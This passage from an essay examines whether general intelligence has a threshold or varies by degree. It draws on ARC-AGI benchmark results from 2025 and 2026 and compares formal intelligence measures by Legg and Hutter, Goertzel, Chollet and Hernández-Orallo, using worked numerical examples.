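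The model does have a threshold at r = 1. After 20 rounds, a mind with r = 0.99 has about 18 concepts and a mind with r = 1.01 has about 22, so the difference is easy to miss. After 1,000 rounds, the first has about 100 concepts and the second has about 2.1 million. Defenders of a threshold expect a delay between when a mind crosses it and when the effect shows, and this delay can occur without any change in mechanism. A mind well below the threshold still gains from every increase in r.

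Critics also doubt that this feedback would matter as much as defenders expect, because other feedback loops are already running. For example, better AI helps researchers build better AI. Critics expect that one more loop would speed up growth without causing an immediate jump.

Defenders expect the new loop to be much faster than the others, because thinking is quicker than experimenting and existing data may be enough to answer many open questions. They cite programs that predict protein folding better than any method people devised by hand. The success of these programs is good evidence that people overlook structure in data they already have, but because the programs are narrow, it's weak evidence that finding such structure takes a general planner.

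### Where would the line go?

The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* argues that there is no principled place to set a threshold for general intelligence. People think with words, mathematical concepts, textbooks and methods for weighing evidence, all of which they had to invent, and they are still inventing more. A threshold that required writing would exclude most of the people who have ever lived, while one that required only learning from experience would include rats.

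The essay argues against drawing the line at the ability to acquire new tools for thinking, because this ability isn't separate from ordinary thought. A mathematician who looks for the mistake in a failed proof is already thinking about their own thinking, and does much the same when inventing a new concept. The ability also keeps developing. Peer review, for instance, helps people find better ways of reasoning.

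The essay also rejects the idea that a mind is a computable approximation of something like AIXI. It compares this to describing a mathematician as an approximation of a search through all possible proofs. Real mathematicians get results by combining many particular ideas, each of which saves computation. This is close to how the scale view accounts for degrees of intelligence.

Failing to find a principled line doesn't prove that there isn't one. The essay also admits that if thinking is a vast assortment of different tools, it is unclear why being good at some things should go with being good at others. A shared planner would explain this, but so would a few tools that are useful almost everywhere.

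The essay accepts one natural threshold, the point at which an AI system becomes smarter than humans. This is a threshold only relative to humans, just as the depth at which a person can no longer stand in a river is relative to that person's height. Crossing either threshold matters enormously, even though intelligence and depth both vary by degree.

### One method or many

A threshold would be more plausible if general intelligence were a single method that a mind either had or lacked. The exploratory post *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* distinguishes compact general intelligence from an ensemble of narrow methods. If general intelligence is compact, some efficient method that isn't a combination of narrower ones works across most real-world subjects, so getting better at prediction in one subject should help in many others. If it is an ensemble, a mind with broad abilities succeeds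 by selecting, creating and combining narrow methods, and progress in one subject does little for the rest. The post tentatively concludes that humans are closer to an ensemble.

Face blindness is part of its evidence. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart, although they generally still recognise objects. In a much rarer condition, people recognise faces but not objects. If the brain used one method for all images, damage that impaired one ability should also impair the other.

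Babies' perception also narrows as they develop. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Another study tested white infants on faces from four racial groups. They recognised faces from all four groups at three months, from two at six months, and only white faces at nine months. The post argues that a fully general method for recognising faces wouldn't narrow like this.

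The narrowing in this second finding shows only that what a baby has learned is specialised, but the way it learns may still be quite general. A neural network trained only on human faces would also end up better at them than at monkey faces, even if the same training method could have taught it both. Other evidence also points to flexible learning. People born blind use the visual cortex for other tasks, such as reading braille, and children recover from brain damage better than adults. Practice at chess or the piano may also build dedicated circuits that nobody is born with.

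A commenter on the post therefore suggests distinguishing three kinds of mind:

- one that applies the same process to every task
- one that creates specialised processes as it needs them
- one that has a fixed set of specialised processes and can do little beyond them

The commenter places humans somewhere between the last two and considers the difference between them a spectrum. The post's author replies that they were mostly thinking of the mind that creates its own specialists. In such a mind, a better way of creating specialists would speed up learning in every new subject but would not improve existing specialists.

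None of these designs settles whether there is a threshold. Levin search is about as compact as a method can be, yet what it can solve depends on how long it runs. An ensemble could improve suddenly at a task that needs several abilities when it gains the last one. The ability to create specialists might be either present or absent, but minds that have it can still differ in how quickly and how well they use it.

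### Language models and new puzzles

AI offers a way to test these views, because researchers can examine many systems of gradually increasing ability. In 2023, a defender of the threshold view argued that language models had not yet crossed the threshold. If a user says that an invented word stands for a number, a model can use the word correctly in a calculation. According to the defender, the model isn't learning anything new, because training has already given it a place to put names and values. On this view, it handles unfamiliar equations, writing styles and board games in a similar way, by filling in the blanks in solutions it already has. It can combine these solutions in countless ways but can't create new kinds of solution. The defender took language models' lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence for this.

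A critic replied that language models probably already had a modest ability to reason about new problems. The critic predicted that a good test would show this ability improving more or less continuously, rather than jumping from nothing to human level.

The AI researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests come close to what the critic had in mind. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition based on these tests, at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle without training. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

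The table shows leading scores by commercial models. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 3% (o3) | – |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | – |
| May 2026 | – | under 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) |
| July 2026 | – | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| September 2026 | – | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
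| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Chollet and colleagues reported the 3 per cent score for o3, an OpenAI model. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, published the December 2025 figure, and its *Results* gives the latest ARC-AGI-2 score. For ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives the May score, and its *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the July score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September result. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the November scores.

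Progress on ARC-AGI-2 fits the critic's prediction fairly well. Scores rose from near zero to near perfect over 18 months, with intermediate scores along the way. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about four months, which looks much more like a jump.

However, a score on such a test does not directly measure generality. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. A year and a half earlier, o3, which could also write essays and computer code, had scored 3 per cent on the test. The program got much of its score from structure that its designers had built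 in for problems like these.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, seems to work more like a mind that creates its own specialists. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it made different tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

The systems around these models are also collections of parts. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that scored 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. But the entry has one large language model at its core, and several of the other parts are there to fit that model on limited hardware. The entry is therefore better evidence about engineering than about whether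 general intelligence is an ensemble.

### Steady learning can produce a sudden score

The clearest sign of a threshold in these results is the gap between models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's list for October and November 2026 includes nine models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Five of them scored between 57 and 82 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and below 6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The other four scored between 91 and 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and above 97 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

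The setup explains some of this gap. OpenAI and Google can run their models with extra software (a "provider adapter") that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with an adapter but 49.8 per cent on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's score dropped from 100 to 70.3 per cent. With the standard scores included, the middle of the range is no longer empty. The list also has no model between 82 and 91 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and a model in that range might have had an intermediate score on the games.

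A model's score also depends on how much it reasons. On the standard setup, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of effort. It scored 17.5 per cent at low effort, 38.6 at medium, 54.8 at high and 62.7 at the maximum, though it broke the pattern by scoring 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. The same model can therefore score at many points between failure and success, depending largely on how much computation it uses, as the scale view would predict. More effort per move also lowered the total cost of the test, from about $38,000 at low effort to $26,000 at the maximum, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves.

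Within a single game, an AI system may still come to understand the rules suddenly. ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that has grasped the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they eventually won. With an adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize calls the model a "step-function change" in what AI can do.

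But a learner can produce such a pattern while its knowledge grows at a constant rate. In the box with 20 switches, the lamp shows the parity of an unknown subset of the switches. The learner tests the switches one at a time, and each test gives it exactly one bit of information. It predicts the lamp's state for every setting and guesses when it can't be sure.

| Switches tested | Settings predicted correctly, on average |
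| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 50.05% |
| 15 | 51.6% |
| 18 | 62.5% |
| 19 | 75% |
| 20 | 100% |

The learner finds out as much from the third test as from the twentieth, but the first 15 tests barely improve its predictions, and the last two raise its score from 62.5 to 100 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the learner suddenly understood the box near the end.

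Long tasks can have the same effect. If a game takes 20 correct steps in a row, a player that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 12 per cent of games, while one that gets each right 99 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent. A rapid rise from near zero to near 100 per cent could therefore come from a threshold or from a test on which small improvements raise scores sharply. Once scores reach the top, the test no longer distinguishes between systems. With an adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of effort.

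### Proofs and inventions

Proofs of open problems are less bounded than puzzles, and in 2026 AI systems produced many of them. Faisal mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's Claude. The 2023 account, which pointed to the absence of breakthroughs, now needs revising. Its defenders could say that AI systems have since crossed the threshold, or that even these proofs only combine known methods. If the second answer is right, there is very little that a system confined to known methods couldn't do. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs out of existing ideas.

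If AI systems have crossed a threshold, though, their abilities are still uneven. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem about networks, but did badly at simple puzzle games. The cause was partly trivial, since the standard setup threw away the model's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

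Inventing methods is harder to reduce to filling in blanks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to find a new way of training AI models. The agents had to match the improvement from a recent human-invented technique they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents lack creativity and judgment in such work.

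There are signs of gradual progress here too. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares models that tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Two earlier models mostly adjusted the existing method, for instance by shortening the training run, while Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas. This doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's finding, because the classifier problem is much narrower than the one in Epoch AI's test and has a clear score to aim for. Together, the two findings suggest that AI systems can invent methods for some problems sooner than for others.

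If general ability has a threshold, crossing it should raise performance on many unrelated tasks at about the same time, whereas if ability is graded, different tasks should become possible at different points. The results so far fit the graded view better. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves 82 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores only 2.6 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, though both tests were designed to be new to it and easy for people. Defenders of a threshold can reply that the model lacks the planner and solves the puzzles by other means, or that it has the planner but can't yet use it in a long game. To rule out both replies, researchers would need a precise description of the planner and a way to look for it inside the model.

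## Can the scale be measured?

If general intelligence is a matter of degree, there should be a precise way to measure how much of it a system has. Several researchers have proposed formulas. In all of them, a learner scores higher for exploiting regularities, but they differ in which regularities count most and in whether using more computation lowers the score.

### Performance in every computable environment

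The best-known formula is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit halves its weight in the sum. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20 bits.

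An agent gets a high score by exploiting regularities in simple environments. An agent that acts at random exploits none and scores close to the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that merely records which action has led to the best rewards after each observation, since that program picks up simple patterns in almost every environment. AIXI has the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, though with a significant gap between theory and current practice.

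Universal intelligence is a matter of degree, so it can show small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The formula has no term for the agent's own computation. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that two agents with identical behaviour get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act. Legg and Hutter left computation out deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is a fair point about how people use the word "intelligent", but leaving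 computation out means that the formula covers only half of the scale view.

The omission also lets an agent score well without discovering anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, in versions of the measure that discount later rewards, an agent can come close to the maximum by memorising what AIXI would do in the first k steps. Suppose each step's reward counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, and the environment can respond in two ways at each step. A table of AIXI's actions for the first 50 steps would have about 10¹⁵ entries, and all later steps would make up only 0.5 per cent of the total value. An agent following the table would score almost as well as AIXI, although all its structure is built in.

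### Two ways to charge for time

Schaul and colleagues want a test that people can run, so they count computing time in two places. For the environment, they replace Kolmogorov complexity with l + log τ, where l is the length of the environment's description and τ is the expected computing time of one episode. With logarithms to base 2, an environment with a 20-bit description and episodes that take 1,024 steps to compute has the same complexity as one with a 30-bit description and episodes that take one step. The description need not be the shortest possible, so a tester can calculate this complexity.

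For the agent, a tester can either divide its performance by the resources it uses or give every agent the same budget. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel chose division in 2010, in a measure he called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. Slightly simplified, it is:

Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g) / Q

The sum covers environments μ and goals g. The weight ν(μ) is the probability of the environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment, V is the agent's expected success, and Q is the computation the agent uses. The measure is "pragmatic" because the weights can reflect the environments and goals that matter in practice.

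Schaul and colleagues call dividing an agent's score by the time it takes "seriously flawed", because "hyperactive" agents can exploit this by acting at random and extremely fast. An agent that scores 0.9 after computing for a second gets 0.9 per second, while one that scores 0.01 by pressing buttons at random for a microsecond gets 10,000 per second.

They prefer a fixed budget. The agent starts in a learning phase, in which rewards don't count, and decides when to switch to the evaluation phase. It can't switch back. Its score is the average reward over the episodes it completes after switching. If the test rewarded improvement, an agent could gain by playing badly on purpose at the start. If every attempt counted, agents would be too cautious to explore. The tester draws environments at random, with simpler ones more likely, and averages the scores, so the estimate improves the longer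 the test runs.

A fixed budget suits the scale view better than division does, because it measures what a learner can achieve with limited resources. But a learner then has a different score for every budget.

### Charging for information

François Chollet's 2019 measure charges for information rather than computation. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises the idea as the ability to acquire new skills from minimal experience. For a single task, the formula is roughly:

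skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond what fits the training examples. Priors are the part of the solution the system contains before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full measure averages this over different ways of teaching the task and over all tasks in a chosen range.

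Of the measures discussed here, this one most clearly separates built-in structure from discovered structure. A learner built with the exact rule of one switch box gets little credit for predicting the lamp, because its priors already contain the whole solution. But the formula leaves out computation. Two programs that have the same priors and find a rule from the same examples get the same score, even if one takes a million steps and the other a trillion.

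### Three learners and three winners

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of measure matters. There are four tasks, A to D, with complexities of one, two, three and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. (Real environments would need far longer descriptions.)

- The cheap specialist scores 1 on task B and 0 on the others. It takes one step per task, and its priors contain the whole solution to B.
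- The middling learner scores 0.6 on every task and takes four steps. Its priors and experience add up to half the information in each solution.
- The costly generalist scores 0.9 on every task and takes 100 steps. It learns wastefully, so its priors and experience add up to twice the information in each solution.

The generalisation difficulty is 0.5 throughout. Goertzel's measure uses the same weights as universal intelligence here, while Chollet's gives the four tasks equal weight.

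| Measure | Specialist | Middling learner | Generalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal intelligence | 0.25 | **0.60** | **0.90** |
| Goertzel's, divided by steps | **0.25** | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| Chollet's, simplified | 0.13 | **0.60** | 0.23 |

The generalist scores highest on universal intelligence, the specialist on Goertzel's measure, and the middling learner on Chollet's. If a learner scores nothing unless it can finish within a fixed budget, the highest scorer depends on the size of that budget. The specialist scores highest with one to three steps per task, the middling learner with four to 99, and the generalist with 100 or more.

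### Capability and generality

None of these scores shows whether a learner does fairly well everywhere or very well in a few places. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why the variance of its results across tasks is a poor measure of this. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has a higher variance than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, but only because its scores are twice as large. An agent that fails at everything has no variance, so it would count as perfectly general. If every result is either a pass or a fail, the variance depends only on the average.

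Hernández-Orallo's alternative takes difficulty into account, since nobody expects a learner to do as well on hard tasks as on easy ones. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, plots the share of tasks a learner can do, ψ(h), against their difficulty h. A task counts as done if the learner's expected result passes some mark, such as being right 70 per cent of the time. The plot gives two separate numbers:

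1. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve, ∫ ψ(h) dh.
2. Generality is 1/√(2m − Ψ²), where m = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh. The square root is called the spread, and it is zero if the learner does every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

The learners in this table have the same capability but very different generality.

| What the learner can do | Capability | Spread | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
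| Every task up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at each difficulty up to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Only the tasks between difficulty 10 and 20 | 10 | 14.1 | 0.07 |

Hernández-Orallo gives examples of three curves with capabilities of about 10.5 and the same variance, 0.24, but with generalities of 0.50, 0.55 and 3.98. In another example, shifting the last curve four units towards harder tasks raises its capability to 14.5 and leaves its generality at 3.98. So a learner can gain capability without becoming more specialised.

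These definitions reverse one argument about computation. Suppose difficulty is the number of bits that a blind search has to find. For the same capability, the learner in the first row never needs more than about 1,000 attempts at a task, while the other two need up to a million. The most general learner therefore needs the least computation. This result assumes that every level of difficulty has equal weight and that the learner searches afresh for each task. A specialist with a trick for one kind of hard task can skip the search.

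In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and co-authors applied the two measures to people, other animals and AI systems. They found that capability and generality do not always go together, and that some very specialised agents are highly capable.

### Who chooses the weights?

Universal intelligence is one of many weighted intelligence measures, which *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines as sums of an agent's expected rewards with non-negative weights on the environments. The choice of weights can decide which agent ranks higher. In the four-task example, the specialist would beat the generalist if task B had more than 90 per cent of the weight.

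Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the choice of reference machine, the universal computer whose programs define K. This choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter enormously for agents.

Their construction can be applied to a lazy agent that always presses the same button. The environment behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent presses that button, but gives no further reward once it presses another. Some reference machine has a very short program for this environment. Suppose this gives the environment half of the weight, and the usual mixture gets 1 per cent. In the usual mixture, the lazy agent scores 0.2 and a clever agent, which tries another button at once, scores 0.8. With the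 new weights, the lazy agent scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.102, while the clever one scores 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

Leike and Hutter show that some choices of reference machine bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. A predictor can recover from bad initial weights because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so bad initial weights can keep it from ever trying an action and learning what it does.

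The lazy agent's machine is contrived, and Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. But nobody has found a principled way to choose one machine. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that even a natural choice gives the simplest problems a very high weight. Two learners that differ only on hard problems will therefore have almost the same score.

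Majumdar examines how changes in the task distribution affect whether an agent counts as broadly competent. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 95 per cent of tasks to qualify, and it currently succeeds on 99 per cent. Moving a little over 4 per cent of the probability onto a task it fails is enough to disqualify it. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small shifts can do this, but the proof covers only shifts larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5 per cent. A tiny shift is enough only if the agent was already close to the threshold. A graded score is more stable, because if performance on each task lies between 0 and 1, moving 4 per cent of the probability changes the average by at most 0.04.

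A tester could try to avoid choosing a distribution by requiring a good average score under every distribution. Majumdar shows that an agent's lowest average across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. In the four-task example, that score is 0 for the specialist, 0.6 for the middling learner and 0.9 for the generalist. If the list includes a task that no learner can do, every learner scores 0.

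Real tests also use a limited number of tasks, and an agent may have adapted to them. Majumdar applies a known bound to this problem. On average, the score on n practice tasks differs from the score on fresh tasks by at most √(2I/n), where I is the information the agent has retained about the practice tasks, in nats. If the agent has retained 50 nats from 10,000 tasks, the average gap is at most 0.1. With 100 tasks, the bound is 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

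The scale has no natural zero point or unit, but a score still means something if the tester publishes the tasks, their weights and the budget.

### Definitions that assume unlimited resources

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, criticises definitions that measure learning efficiency while assuming unlimited data, computing power and time, which Chen argues nobody has. Chen also argues that these definitions give strange results. Under them, human intelligence would decline with age, because children learn many things faster than adults. And if one student quickly masters 90 per cent of a subject and then slows down, while another starts slowly but finishes faster, their ranking depends on when they are tested.

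Chen says Chollet assumes unlimited resources. That doesn't fit how Chollet's formula treats data, since it lowers a learner's score for every piece of relevant experience the learner needs. The criticism applies better to computation, because a learner can use any amount of it without lowering its score.

Some other definitions include limits on resources. According to Chen, a 2018 survey asked experts about nine definitions of intelligence, and the most popular, with 56 per cent in agreement, was by the AI researcher Pei Wang. It describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire, compress and use structure that improves prediction and control. The structure has to be useful, so a large random table doesn't count as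 intelligent merely because it stores a lot. This definition is very close to the scale view, but it doesn't include a way to calculate a score.

An idealised measure can still be useful as an upper bound, which is how *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI. Using it to rank real systems is misleading, because a learner can then rank higher with more computation than anyone could provide.

### One dimension or several?

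A single number loses little information if different abilities rise and fall together, as they largely do in people. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and he called the common factor g. But g describes differences within a population, so it doesn't show whether a particular person succeeds evenly or fails at one kind of task. Spearman also found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group with low ability but only 0.47 in a group with normal ability. Later researchers have disputed whether this difference is real and how to explain it.

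AI systems are less uniform. Hernández-Orallo cites a competition for programs that play many video games, in which different algorithms did best on different games. Hernández-Orallo's 2019 study did not find Spearman's pattern in the competition's 2015 results or in a set of simple artificial agents. More recently, Inkling 2 Small succeeded on ARC-AGI-2 but failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-3, which shows how badly one test can predict another.

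Power, breadth and the amount of computation used can also vary separately. A chess program is powerful and narrow and needs little computation, while natural selection has solved an enormous range of problems but takes many generations over each. On the scale view, these quantities still constrain one another, so a learner with a fixed amount of computation can usually gain breadth only by finding more structure or giving up some performance. Testing that claim requires measuring the three separately. A low score on Goertzel's measure alone doesn't show whether a system performs badly or just uses a lot of computation.

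When a scale keeps several dimensions, some systems can't be ranked against each other. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* calls one model more general than another if it passes a threshold on more tasks and at least matches the other model on every task that the other model passes. By this rule, neither the generalist nor the specialist in the four-task example is more general, because the specialist is better at task B. The generalist is more general than the middling learner at a threshold of 0.8, but not at 0.5, because both then pass all four tasks.

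Bakshi goes much further, listing 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and arguing that progress on one does not amount to progress on the others. On this view, researchers should judge a system by its whole profile. But with 23 separate scores, nearly every system would beat every other on at least one, so few comparisons would have an overall winner. Two or three dimensions seem a better compromise for testing the scale view.

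### Plotting scores against cost

In practice, the ARC Prize leaderboard uses two dimensions, plotting each system's score against its cost per task without converting one into the other. A system that scores higher and costs less than another is better, but if it scores higher and costs more, the choice depends on the buyer's budget.

In December 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at about $2.20 per task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent at about $30 per task. Neither was better on both score and cost. Dividing score by cost would have favoured Opus by nearly ten to one, but that ratio is little help to someone who needs the harder puzzles solved.

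A model that uses more computation per move can cost less overall. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored higher at maximum effort than at low effort and cost less in total. A tester who looked only at the computation used for each move would have wrongly concluded that low effort was cheaper.

Cost in dollars is a rough measure of computation, because prices also depend on hardware, competition and each company's profit margin. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored about 88 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test at an estimated $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 per task. The cost per task for a similar score had fallen by a factor of nearly 400, but the figures don't show how much of the drop came from using fewer steps and how much from a lower price per step.

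The plot also leaves out the computation used in training. A model that did most of its searching during training therefore appears to need less computation than a program that starts each puzzle from scratch, even if it used far more overall. Leaving out training is the right choice for a company that wants to buy answers. To test whether broad learners need more computation, researchers would have to add a share of each system's training computation, and that share depends on how many other tasks the same training serves.
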